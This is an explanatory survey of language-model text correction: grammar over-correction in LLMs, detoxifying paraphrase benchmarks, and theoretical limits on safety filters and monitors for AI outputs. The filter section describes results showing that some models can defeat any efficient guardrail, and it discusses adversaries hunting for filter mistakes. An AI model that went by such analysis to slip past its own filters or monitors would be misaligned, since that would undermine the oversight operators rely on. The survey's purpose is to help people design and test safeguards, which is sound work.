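In *Multilingual in Name Only?*, Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 write 93 stories in Urdu, and a native speaker marked the faults. The stories contained 316 grammar errors in 151,965 words, about one in every 480 words. GPT-5.1 made one in about 680 words and Qwen one in about 310. Many of the errors involved features that English lacks. In one sentence, GPT-5.1 treated the feminine Urdu noun for a dog's bark as masculine and used masculine forms for the words that had to agree with it.

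No comparable count seems to exist for English. The rate is probably much lower, since Adeeba and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which the best commercial models matched or exceeded human writers on fluency in English short stories. Models do worse in languages with little written text. For Tulu, a language of southern India, *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026) reports that human evaluators put grammatical accuracy at 78% to 85%, even with carefully structured prompts. A shortage of speakers may matter more than difficult grammar. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested models on the forms of invented words in four languages, and the models did worst in Catalan.

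Models can also write a language well without being able to proofread it. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that models that translate competently are close to chance at judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and that they accept faulty sentences more often than they reject correct ones. This may be partly because the same errors are common in their training data.

### Why needless edits count for more

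To score a corrector, researchers compare its edits with those of human annotators and count an edit as right only if the annotators also made it. Most tests combine precision and recall in a score called *F0.5*:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R}$$

The F1 score used for redaction tools treats precision and recall equally, but F0.5 gives more weight to precision. A corrector with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.45 has an F0.5 of 0.60. Swapping the two figures lowers F0.5 to 0.48 but leaves F1 at 0.53.

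Suppose a text contains 100 errors. The first corrector fixes 45 and makes about 24 needless edits to text that was already acceptable. The second fixes 65 but makes about 79 needless edits, so its 20 extra corrections come with about 55 more needless edits. A writer who reviews the edits has to reject each needless one, and a program that applies them automatically may introduce new mistakes. In teaching, needless edits also mark errors where students made none.

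How well F0.5 measures a corrector depends on the annotators' choices. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) quotes a test sentence in which students cannot "get away from" the sunshine when the semester "start". The annotators changed "start" to "starts" and "get away from" to "get over". A corrector that makes only the first change loses recall, although many editors would prefer its version.

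### Asking a chat model to change less

A chat model can correct grammar without special training, but it tends to polish the text as well. If asked to correct "Their going to be late", it might write "They will be late", which is grammatical but changes more than necessary.

Karpo and Chernodub tested seven models on BEA-2019, a standard collection of essays written mostly by learners of English. They first asked the models to fix all grammar and spelling errors. Precision was often below 45%, meaning that more than half of the edits did not match the annotators' edits. Telling the models to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase raised F0.5, a score that weights precision more heavily than recall, by 1.1 to 10.9 points (on a scale of 0 to 100) in six of the seven models, but recall fell by 6 to 22 points.

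The table shows the strongest model with hand-written prompts and the only open model. The last prompt for each adds eight sample corrections and a list of 25 error types.

| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, plain | 57.6 | 51.1 | 56.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, minimal edits | 70.2 | 30.7 | 55.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with examples and list | 66.5 | 41.3 | 59.3 |
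| Qwen3-8B, plain | 45.3 | 46.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, minimal edits | 56.4 | 27.6 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, with examples and list | 57.8 | 29.7 | 48.6 |

Asking for minimal edits did not help Claude Opus 4.6, because it then missed many more errors. Adding the examples and list recovered about half of the lost recall and gave an F0.5 of 59.28, the best result from hand-written prompts with one sentence per request.

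Sending several sentences at once also reduced over-correction. As the number of sentences per request rose from 1 to 120, the share that Gemini 3.1-Pro left unchanged rose from 33.8% to 50.5%. Karpo and Chernodub suggest that the model gives each sentence less attention and mainly corrects clear errors, but they didn't test this explanation. For the three strongest models, about 15 sentences per request worked best.

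They then had Claude Opus 4.6 help refine the prompts. With the refined prompt, Gemini 3.1-Pro scored 78.32 on the separate BEA-2019 test set, just below the best single fine-tuned model's 78.70. These scores aren't comparable with the 59.28 because that comes from the development set. With the same prompt and batch size, Qwen3-8B scored 50.7 on the development set and 67.7 on the test set.

The refined prompts don't work equally well for every model. One written for Gemini 3 Flash made Qwen3-8B miss 93% of the errors. The commercial models may also have been trained on parts of BEA-2019, since its training and development sets are public.

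The fine-tuned model that scored 78.70 learned from its training examples when to leave a sentence unchanged. Its developers gradually increased the share of examples that needed no correction, whereas earlier developers often removed them.

### Voting on single edits

Goto and colleagues reduce over-correction by having a model correct the same sentence several times. A real error usually has only one or two natural corrections, so most versions should fix it the same way, while optional style changes should differ between versions.

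The model writes eight versions of each sentence at a temperature of 1. A program lists the edits in each version and counts how many versions contain each edit. If $E_i$ is the set of edits in version $i$, the program keeps edit $e$ when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} \mathbf{1}[e \in E_i] \ge \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the number of votes an edit needs. Suppose all eight versions change "Their" to "They're", two change "going to be" to "will be", and one changes "late" to "delayed". With a threshold of seven, the program makes only the first change. It can therefore produce a good sentence even if every version contains a needless edit, whereas choosing one of the eight would keep that version's needless edit.

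The table compares voting with a tagger and a rewriter on two test sets. BEA-2019 contains many errors, while CWEB-G is website text with few.

| System | BEA-2019 precision | Recall | F0.5 | CWEB-G precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagger (GECToR, 0.4 billion weights) | 79.3 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 56.1 | 28.3 | 46.9 |
| Rewriter (T5, 0.8 billion weights) | 76.9 | 62.3 | 73.4 | 45.0 | 47.4 | 45.4 |
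| Qwen3-8B, one version | 54.8 | 62.9 | 56.3 | 36.0 | 53.5 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, voting | 73.8 | 53.7 | 68.7 | 42.0 | 46.8 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one version | 52.3 | 61.6 | 54.0 | 19.8 | 61.5 | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, voting | 66.9 | 51.5 | 63.1 | 37.9 | 33.1 | 36.9 |

Voting on the edits in several corrected versions raised Qwen3-8B's F0.5 on BEA-2019 from 56.3 to 68.7. Choosing the one version that agreed best with the others gave 66.2, so most of the gain didn't depend on combining edits. For Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a version that way was slightly worse than writing only one, so the whole gain came from voting on edits.

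Voting requires the model to generate eight times as much text, and the tagger still scored higher on both test sets with a twentieth of the weights. Voting is most useful in languages with too few corrected sentences to train a tagger. It raised scores for all three models tested in Czech, Ukrainian and Hindi, but lowered them in German, where the test sentences contained more errors. It also lowered Qwen3-8B's F0.5 from 72.5 to 70.6 on JFLEG, an English test that rewards natural phrasing as well as correct grammar.

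The versions can all agree on an edit that isn't needed. On CWEB-G, Llama-3.1-8B did best when an edit required all eight votes, but even these unanimous edits matched the annotators' only 38% of the time. A model can consistently reword text that the annotators saw no reason to change.

Park and colleagues first made GPT-3.5 over-correct by telling it to find as many errors as it could. This gave a recall of 69.4% on the BEA-2019 test set but a precision of only 51.9%. They then fine-tuned a T5 model that read both the original sentence and GPT-3.5's version. Half of its training examples had the annotators' full correction as the target. In the other half, the target kept GPT-3.5's correct edits and restored the original wording everywhere else. The T5 model raised precision to 78.0%, while recall fell slightly to 67.8%, for an F0.5 of 75.7.

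### Learners' errors and models' errors

BEA-2019 is a poor guide to how these systems would perform on text from a chatbot, because learners make far more errors. Suppose a corrector finds 90% of errors and makes one needless edit per 1,000 words:

| Text | Errors per 1,000 words | Errors fixed | Needless edits | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's essay (invented rate) | 50 | 45 | 1 | 98% |
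| Urdu stories by current models | 2 | 1.8 | 1 | 64% |
| Fluent English (invented rate) | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1 | 8% |

The corrector behaves the same way in all three cases, but in the last it makes about 11 needless edits for every error it fixes. The same effect appears in real text, where every system in the results table had precision 19 to 33 points lower on CWEB-G than on BEA-2019. Text from a model that writes good English may contain even fewer errors than the CWEB-G websites, so an operator could easily make it worse by running the corrector on all of it.

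The errors also differ in kind. Learners confuse verb forms and prepositions, while the models in the Urdu study often contradicted facts from earlier in the story. One story used the word for a father's mother to refer to a mother's mother, and some stories about women switched to masculine verbs partway through. Each sentence may be grammatical on its own, so a corrector trained on separate sentences is unlikely to detect these errors.

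Adeeba and colleagues gave 15 of the model-written Urdu stories to GPT-5.5 and told it to make the smallest possible fixes. It matched about 90% of the language errors that people had marked, including errors in grammar, agreement and spelling. It missed the long-range changes of gender and cultural mistakes such as the cremation of a Muslim character. The result is encouraging for local errors, but the sample is small and the 90% figure doesn't account for needless edits.

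The *M-GATE* results suggest that if a model accepts an error because it was common in its training data, a corrector trained on similar data may accept it too. Operators should therefore test a corrector on a few hundred passages from their own chatbot, and count both the errors it fixes and the good sentences it changes.

### Rewording offensive sentences

*Detoxifying paraphrase* means rewriting an offensive sentence politely while keeping its meaning. For example, "They're going to be late, you idiot" becomes "They're going to be late". Developers train rewriting models on pairs of offensive and polite sentences, much as they train grammar correctors.

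Much of the recent work on rewording offensive sentences comes from TextDetox, a series of competitions. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with 600 offensive test sentences in each of 15 languages. The organisers had people rewrite the sentences for comparison and told them to delete words only as a last resort.

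The competition's *joint score* multiplies three scores between 0 and 1 for each sentence and averages the products over all $n$ sentences:

$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{politeness}_i \times \text{meaning}_i \times \text{fluency}_i$$

A toxicity classifier scores politeness. To score meaning, a program turns the original sentence, the new sentence and the human rewrite into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. A model built to grade translations scores fluency.

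Multiplying the scores for politeness, meaning and fluency prevents a system from making up for a serious fault in one area with high scores in the others. A program that replaces every insult with "Have a nice day" might score 1 for politeness, 0.2 for meaning and 1 for fluency. The product is 0.2, while the average would be 0.73. Multiplying also lowers the scores of good rewrites, since 0.9 on all three gives a joint score of only 0.73.

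### What the TextDetox results show

Dementieva and colleagues ranked the 2025 entries twice. For the second ranking, they replaced the automatic scores for politeness and meaning with scores from a language model they had fine-tuned on human ratings. The table covers the nine languages for which entrants had training data.

| System | Automatic score | Language-model judge | English only, automatic | English only, judge |
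|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.854 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.846 |
| DeepSeek, several rewrites, best one kept | 0.685 | 0.812 | 0.742 | 0.893 |
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | 0.685 | 0.798 | 0.734 | 0.871 |
| mT0, fine-tuned in 2024 | 0.675 | 0.768 | 0.727 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4 with a simple prompt | 0.637 | 0.715 | 0.708 | 0.858 |
| Delete words on a list | 0.536 | 0.558 | 0.473 | 0.453 |
| Leave the sentence unchanged | 0.475 | 0.432 | 0.353 | 0.370 |

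A program that does nothing scores 0.475 on the automatic measure, because an unchanged sentence keeps all of its meaning and the classifier rates some test sentences as less than fully toxic. The scores are therefore easier to interpret as a share of the distance between the score for doing nothing and the score for the human rewrites. The best system covers 55% of that distance on the automatic measure and 97% on the judge's scores.

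The automatic measure gives the human rewrites an advantage because it scores text by its similarity to them. The judge's scores for politeness and meaning are probably a better guide, because it was trained on people's ratings. None of the language models the organisers tried matched people's fluency ratings well, so fluency was still scored automatically. The claim that some systems beat people in English therefore still needs a direct test with human readers.

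Results were worse in the six languages without training data. The best average in those languages was 0.643 on the automatic measure, compared with 0.847 for people. The winning system in Tatar relied partly on replacing listed words, and it beat systems built on much larger models.

Removing more of the offensive wording often removes more of the meaning. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition entry that marks listed offensive words in a sentence, rewrites the sentence and checks the result with a classifier. If the classifier puts the probability that the result is toxic above 0.5, the program rewrites it again. The entry scored a high 0.922 for politeness but only 0.604 for preserving meaning. Its official joint score was 0.612, lower than the 0.675 for mT0, the model Lai-Lopez and colleagues had started from and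 fine-tuned further.

El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trade-off in *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*. They told GPT-4.1-mini exactly which words to remove from each sentence. Its meaning score rose from 0.74 to 0.85, while its politeness score fell from 0.82 to 0.74. The joint score rose from 0.33 to 0.41 because the model stopped rewriting harmless parts of the sentence. These joint scores are lower than those in the table partly because El Attar and colleagues measured fluency by how closely the spelling matched a human rewrite, which lowers the score of good rewrites that use different words.

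Human ratings can be much higher than automatic scores. For the 2024 competition, Najafi, Tavan and Colreavy fine-tuned a model on pairs of sentences, then used reinforcement learning with a toxicity classifier as the reward (*Marsan at PAN 2024 TextDetox*, 2024). Before reinforcement learning, the model's automatic joint score for English was 0.518 on the development data. In the final manual evaluation, the system scored 0.89 for English and 0.70 for Russian.

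All of these tests leave out the hardest cases. The Japanese annotator looked at 3,488 sentences to find 600 that could be rewritten, and rejected most of the others because everything in them was offensive. For French, a language model first screened the candidates and removed about half of the most toxic ones, which it judged impossible to rewrite without drastically changing their content. The scores therefore apply only to sentences that have a polite version, which excludes many insults.

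### When politeness changes the message

Whether a polite version keeps the meaning depends on what the insult contributes to the sentence:

| Original | Polite version | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "They're going to be late, you idiot." | "They're going to be late." | The reader no longer sees that the sender is angry |
| "Ben is an idiot." | "Ben made a mistake." | An opinion becomes a claim about something Ben did |
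| "Call me by noon, idiot, or you'll regret it." | "Please call me by noon." | The threat disappears |
| "My manager called me an idiot." | "My manager criticised me." | The complaint loses its evidence |

In the first row, the tone changes but the facts stay the same. A writing assistant can safely remove the insult from its own draft because it has no anger to express. If a person wrote the message, they may have meant to express anger, so the assistant should offer the polite version as a suggestion.

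The sentence in the second row has no good polite version because it contains only an insult. "Ben made a mistake" is polite and fluent but may be false. Blocking the sentence or asking the sender to rephrase it would be more honest than inventing a milder claim. If a platform softened the message in the third row before delivery, it would hide a warning that the recipient needs.

In the last row, the insult should stay because the sentence isn't abusive and the exact word may matter to whoever investigates the complaint. Insults in court transcripts, news reports and dialogue in novels should stay too. A grammar corrector can do similar damage by fixing errors in a quotation. If the manager wrote "Their going to be late, you idiot", an employee who quotes the message should be able to keep both the insult and the misspelling.

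A program that skips text inside quotation marks could still reword "My manager called me an idiot", which has none. To decide whether to edit a sentence, the program has to work out who is speaking and why they repeat the insult. The joint score doesn't measure this, because it goes up when a sentence is made polite, whether or not the sentence needed rewriting. A company considering a paraphraser should add quotations, complaints and other acceptable sentences to its tests and count how many the program changes. If the program replaces a name with a stand-in, the company can restore the name from a stored list, but it can recover a reworded complaint only from a saved copy of the original.

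## What filters can guarantee, alone and combined

Even the best filters sometimes block acceptable text and let through text they should block. Better engineering can prevent many of these mistakes, but whether it could prevent them all depends on the rule the filter enforces. Amer, Kinczel and Long prove this in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a technical report from November 2026.

### When a perfect filter exists

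In the proof, a *policy* is a set $B$ of forbidden texts. A filter $F$ takes a prompt $u$ and an answer $w$, then returns 1 to block the answer or 0 to pass it. The filter is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden answer, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both. A filter can be sound by blocking everything or permissive by blocking nothing, so only exactness is hard to achieve.

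A policy is *decidable* if some algorithm can take any text and, after a finite number of steps, correctly report whether the policy forbids it. Amer and colleagues show that if a model can produce every finite text, then

$$\text{an exact filter for } B \text{ exists} \iff B \text{ is decidable}$$

One direction is easy. If an algorithm can decide the policy, the filter runs that algorithm on each answer and blocks the forbidden ones.

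For the other direction, suppose an exact filter exists. We can use it to decide whether the policy forbids a text $w$. The filter also needs a prompt, and it is only guaranteed to be right about answers that the model can give to that prompt, so the algorithm first searches for a prompt that can produce $w$. Let $G(u, r)$ be the model's answer to prompt $u$ when the *seed* $r$ fixes all its random choices. The algorithm goes through every pair of prompt and seed in a fixed order until it finds one for which $G(u, r) = w$. This search always ends because the model can produce every text. The algorithm then runs the filter on that prompt and $w$. The filter is exact, so its verdict is correct and the policy is decidable.

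If a policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only 500, a programmer could store the right verdicts for those 500 texts in a table and use the filter for everything else. The result would decide the policy, which is impossible. By similar reasoning, every sound filter blocks infinitely many permitted texts. A filter that makes random choices is still wrong at least half the time on some text. The theorem also applies to a language model used as a filter and to ten filters in a row, which together form one larger filter.

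### Banned phrases and harmful programs

A list of banned phrases is a decidable policy because a program can find every listed phrase in one pass through the text. Patterns for phone numbers are also decidable. So are the rules of JSON, which is why a token mask can guarantee a valid format.

No filter can correctly judge, for every program, whether running it would do harm. Suppose a company wants to block programs that would delete a user's files. For any program P, we can write a program Q that simulates P without touching any files and then, if P finishes, deletes the user's files. Q is harmful exactly when P finishes, so a filter that always judged Q correctly could be used to determine whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

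*Rice's theorem* (1953) extends this to any policy based only on the results programs return, unless it forbids all programs or none. Amer and colleagues restate the theorem for actions, because a program can do harm without ever finishing.

| Policy | Is an exact filter possible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase from a fixed list | Yes | One pass through the text finds every phrase |
| No program that deletes files in its first million steps | Yes | The filter can run the program for a million steps |
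| No program that ever deletes files | No | The filter would have to know which programs finish |
| No false statement about adding whole numbers | Yes | A known algorithm decides these statements |
| No false statement about adding and multiplying them | No | It follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem |

The table assumes that the model can produce any text. It shows that a small change can make a rule enforceable but may also weaken it. For example, a program that waits two million steps before deleting files would pass the filter in the second row.

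Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had already applied Rice's theorem to language models in *LLM Censorship*. They distinguished rules about a text's form, such as a ban on listed slurs, from rules about its meaning, such as a ban on instructions for illegal activities. They argued that no algorithm can reliably enforce rules about meaning on texts that describe programs. Amer and colleagues credit them with half of the new theorem for this class of policies.

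Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, or to answers of limited length. They still expected the problem to be hard in practice, as it is for antivirus software. Another of their arguments covers short answers and relies on the fact that a text's meaning depends on what its reader knows. They recommended borrowing methods from computer security, such as access controls and user monitoring. Restricting a model to pre-approved answers would also prevent unexpected ones, but would make the model much less useful.

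This doesn't prove that offensive language is undecidable, because the theorem applies only to a policy that sorts every text into forbidden or permitted. Nobody has written one for offensiveness that most people would accept. An operator could define a text as offensive if a particular classifier scores it above 0.5, and a filter could enforce that rule perfectly, but it would still pass the Hindi insult that Perspective missed. The difficulty with insults is writing the rule, while harmful programs are hard to filter even when the rule is precise.

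Amer and colleagues have a result about texts that lead a reader to do harm. They caution that it is not a theorem about persuasion, because it assumes a reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory.

### Filters that would take too long

An exact filter may exist but be too slow to use. Ball, Gluch and colleagues study this problem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026). They call a filter efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

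Their results depend on three assumptions from cryptography. *One-way functions* are easy to compute but hard to reverse. *Public-key encryption* lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can read it. A *time-lock puzzle* is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

| Type of filter | Filters that fail | Assumption |
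|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Those that run much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompt filter, when the user and model share a secret | All efficient ones | One-way functions exist |
| Prompt filter, when the model has a public key | All efficient ones | Public-key encryption exists |
| Output filter, under a particular definition of harm | All efficient ones, even if slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |

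Each result shows that *some* model defeats the filters in its row. For the prompt filters, the model provably gives harmful answers to certain prompts that the filter cannot distinguish from harmless ones. For the output filters, given any model, there is another, about equally fast, that can give harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's.

These models are artificial, and the definition of harm in the last row is chosen to make the proof work. The theorems therefore don't show that filters fail on any existing chatbot. Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their main result are contrived, but point out that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial later caused real losses. In 2016, for example, somebody exploited one to steal more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network. The theorems are a good reason to reject any promise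 that filters will work on every possible model.

Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise, as with insults. They are more concerned with answers whose harm appears only later, such as a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of client.

The theorems are also limited to filters that work from outside the model. They don't cover probes that read the model's internal numbers, like the one Cunningham and colleagues built, but that doesn't prove the probe is reliable.

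### Whether the assumptions still hold

In autumn 2026, AI systems overturned several long-held assumptions about hard problems, so the three assumptions in the table may no longer hold.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, but said the findings leave intact the US government's *post-quantum* standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in a blog post, Computational Complexity's *Cryptography Primer* (2026), that The New York Times reported a weakness in elliptic-curve systems, a common kind of public-key encryption. He thinks the weaknesses almost surely don't extend to secret-key encryption or hash functions. Secure secret-key encryption requires one-way functions, so the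 assumption that they exist looks safe.

The assumption about public-key encryption holds if even one system is secure, and the main candidates use *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on some lattices with extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimates that using this attack to break even the weakest version of the current standards would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without this structure, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them.

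Goldwasser (2026), one of Ball's co-authors, draws the same conclusion in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the CIRG assessment also supports this conclusion.

Time-lock puzzles are a little less certain. The puzzle in Ball and colleagues' proofs relies on the arithmetic behind RSA, another public-key system, and would fail if large numbers became easy to factor. But Ball and colleagues also cite newer puzzles based on a version of *learning with errors*, a lattice problem. The November attack affects only structured versions of that problem and needs a quantum computer.

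OpenAI's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis in October looks more threatening at first. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the new algorithm solves a formula with $n$ variables and a fixed maximum clause length in roughly

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

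steps. This is less than exponential time but still far more than polynomial time, and the algorithm doesn't speed up every problem that can be translated into 3-SAT. CIRG mentions that researchers have used it for slightly faster attacks on structured lattices. The filters in Ball and colleagues' theorems have at most polynomial time, so an attack this slow should be out of their reach.

All three assumptions would fail if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve. That question was still open in early December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). The theorems therefore still depend on unproven assumptions, but none of the autumn's results disproves those assumptions.

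### What the theorems leave open

The decidability theorem applies to mistakes among all possible texts, most of which no model will ever write, so it sets no minimum for the average error rate in use. Suppose a company's chatbot gives one of 10,000 standard answers 99.9% of the time. If people check those answers correctly and list the acceptable ones, a filter can pass the answers on the list and block everything else. It will never pass a forbidden answer and will wrongly block at most 0.1% of answers, whatever the policy. Amer and colleagues prove that such a list exists for any error rate above zero and any fixed pattern of use. For a general chatbot, which rarely gives the same long answer twice, the list would be impossibly long.

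The theorem also assumes that answers can be any length. If a system limits their length, there are only finitely many possible answers, and a table with the right verdict for each would be an exact filter. But even at 20 tokens, there are far too many possible texts to build such a table. And if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can produce the right table for every length limit.

Exact enforcement is much more practical for actions. A *monitor* checks each action a program is about to take and can stop the program before it acts. For example, it can block a file deletion when the program attempts one, without having to predict whether the program ever will. This works if the operator can list the forbidden actions and the monitor can intercept every action the program takes.

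If an assistant can send emails, a monitor can enforce a rule against writing to anyone outside the company by checking each address before the message goes out. A rule against sending offensive emails is harder to enforce, because the monitor has to judge the text and so has all the problems of an output filter.

### Stating and testing an error rate

Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about meaning or effects should specify a tolerated error rate, the kind of use it applies to, and how hard people might try to get around the filter. For example, a company can test the claim that a filter misses at most 0.1% of insults in customer chats.

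To claim with 95% confidence that its filter misses fewer than 0.1% of offensive texts, a company needs to test it on about 3,000 offensive texts without a single miss, or about 4,700 with one. If a filter's true miss rate is $m$, the chance that it catches all of $n$ independent offensive texts is $(1-m)^n$, and at a miss rate of 0.1% this falls to 5% when $n$ is about 3,000. If one answer in 1,000 is offensive, people would have to read about three million answers to find 3,000 offensive ones. Testers can write offensive examples instead, but the result may not hold for real conversations.

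A low average error rate gives little protection against people who deliberately look for the filter's mistakes. Let $\alpha$ be the share of uses by such people, $\sigma$ their chance of success in one use, and $\lambda$ the minimum cost of a success. The expected loss per use is then at least

$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

however well the filter performs on ordinary conversations. If one use in 1,000 is an attempt, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs at least $10,000, a million uses will cost at least $200,000 on average. The success rate has to come from separate tests in which people try to defeat the filter.

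Amer and colleagues also argue that blocking more text is not automatically safer, because the blocked text may include a warning or a remedy. For instance, a filter that blocks every quoted threat would stop a chatbot from helping someone write a police report about one. The specification should therefore limit false alarms as well as misses, and name who will review disputed cases.

### When two filters make the same mistakes

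Operators often use several methods together, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of offensive texts, and the program blocks a text if either filter flags it. If their mistakes are independent, both filters will miss $0.05 \times 0.05$, or 0.25%, of offensive texts. If they miss exactly the same texts, the combined miss rate is still 5%.

Most pairs will fall somewhere between these extremes. With miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, and a correlation $\rho$ between the two filters' misses, the combined rate is

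$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

| Correlation between misses | Offensive texts that both filters miss | Per 1,000 offensive texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 7 |
| 0.3 | 1.68% | 17 |
| 0.5 | 2.63% | 26 |
| 1 | 5% | 50 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 almost triples the combined miss rate, and filters with different designs can be more correlated than that. Suppose that 90% of offensive texts are obvious and each filter misses 1% of them. The other 10% are subtle, such as the remark about sandbags and timekeeping, and each filter misses 41% of those. Each filter then misses 5% overall. Even if their mistakes are independent within each group, both filters will miss 1.7% of the texts, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected from independence. Adding a third filter with the same weakness would reduce this to 0.7%, whereas three fully independent filters would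 all miss about 0.01%.

Separate miss rates, such as those from BELLS-O, don't show how often two filters miss the same texts. To measure that, an operator has to run both filters on the same offensive texts and count how many get past both. Suppose each filter misses 50 of 1,000 texts, and 17 of those texts get past both. The second filter then misses 34% of the texts that the first one missed, compared with 5% overall. Fifty texts is a small sample, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 22% to 48%.

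Cunningham and colleagues' work on Anthropic's weapons filters is encouraging because their probe and larger classifier tended to make different mistakes. This is plausible, since the probe uses the model's internal numbers while the classifier uses the text. But the result covers only one pair of filters on one narrow subject, so we can't use it to estimate how often two filters for offensive language would make the same mistakes. Two classifiers trained on the same labelled online comments probably share more mistakes.

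The overlap can be almost complete when developers use one classifier at several stages. Suppose a model writes 100 offensive answers a day, and a classifier recognises 80 of them. If developers use it to steer the model and the steering works perfectly, only the other 20 remain. An output filter based on the same classifier will then catch none of them, even though its miss rate in tests on ordinary text was only 20%.

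### How false alarms add up

Adding a second filter also adds false alarms. If the two filters' errors are independent and each has a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the result depends on the rule for combining them:

| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Use one filter | 5% | 1% |
| Block if either filter flags the text | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Block only if both flag it | 9.75% | 0.01% |

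If any one of five such filters could block a text, the false-alarm rate would be 4.9%. Operators can lower this rate by raising each filter's threshold, but then each filter misses more of the texts it should block.

When offensive answers are rare, the extra false alarms far outnumber the extra catches. If 1,000 of a million answers are offensive, adding a second independent filter under the "either" rule catches about 48 more offensive answers and wrongly blocks about 9,900 more acceptable ones, or 208 for each extra catch. If the misses overlap as in the example with subtle insults, the second filter catches only 33 more, with about 300 false alarms for each.

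Cunningham and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their separate filters for requests and answers refused almost twice as much real traffic as a single classifier that read both together. Some of those refusals may have been justified, and the classifiers differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from having two filters. False alarms that overlap can still do harm. If two filters both mistake the same dialect for abuse, adding the second hardly raises the total number of false alarms, but speakers of that dialect still get most of them.

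The order of the methods matters too, because a later step can undo an earlier guarantee. A check against a list of known phone numbers is exact for the formats it covers, but a program that rewrites the answer afterwards could put a number back, so the check should come last. A token mask can guarantee valid JSON such as `{"phone": 5550142}`, but a redaction tool that changes this to `{"phone": [PHONE]}` makes it invalid, so the program needs to check the format again after redaction.
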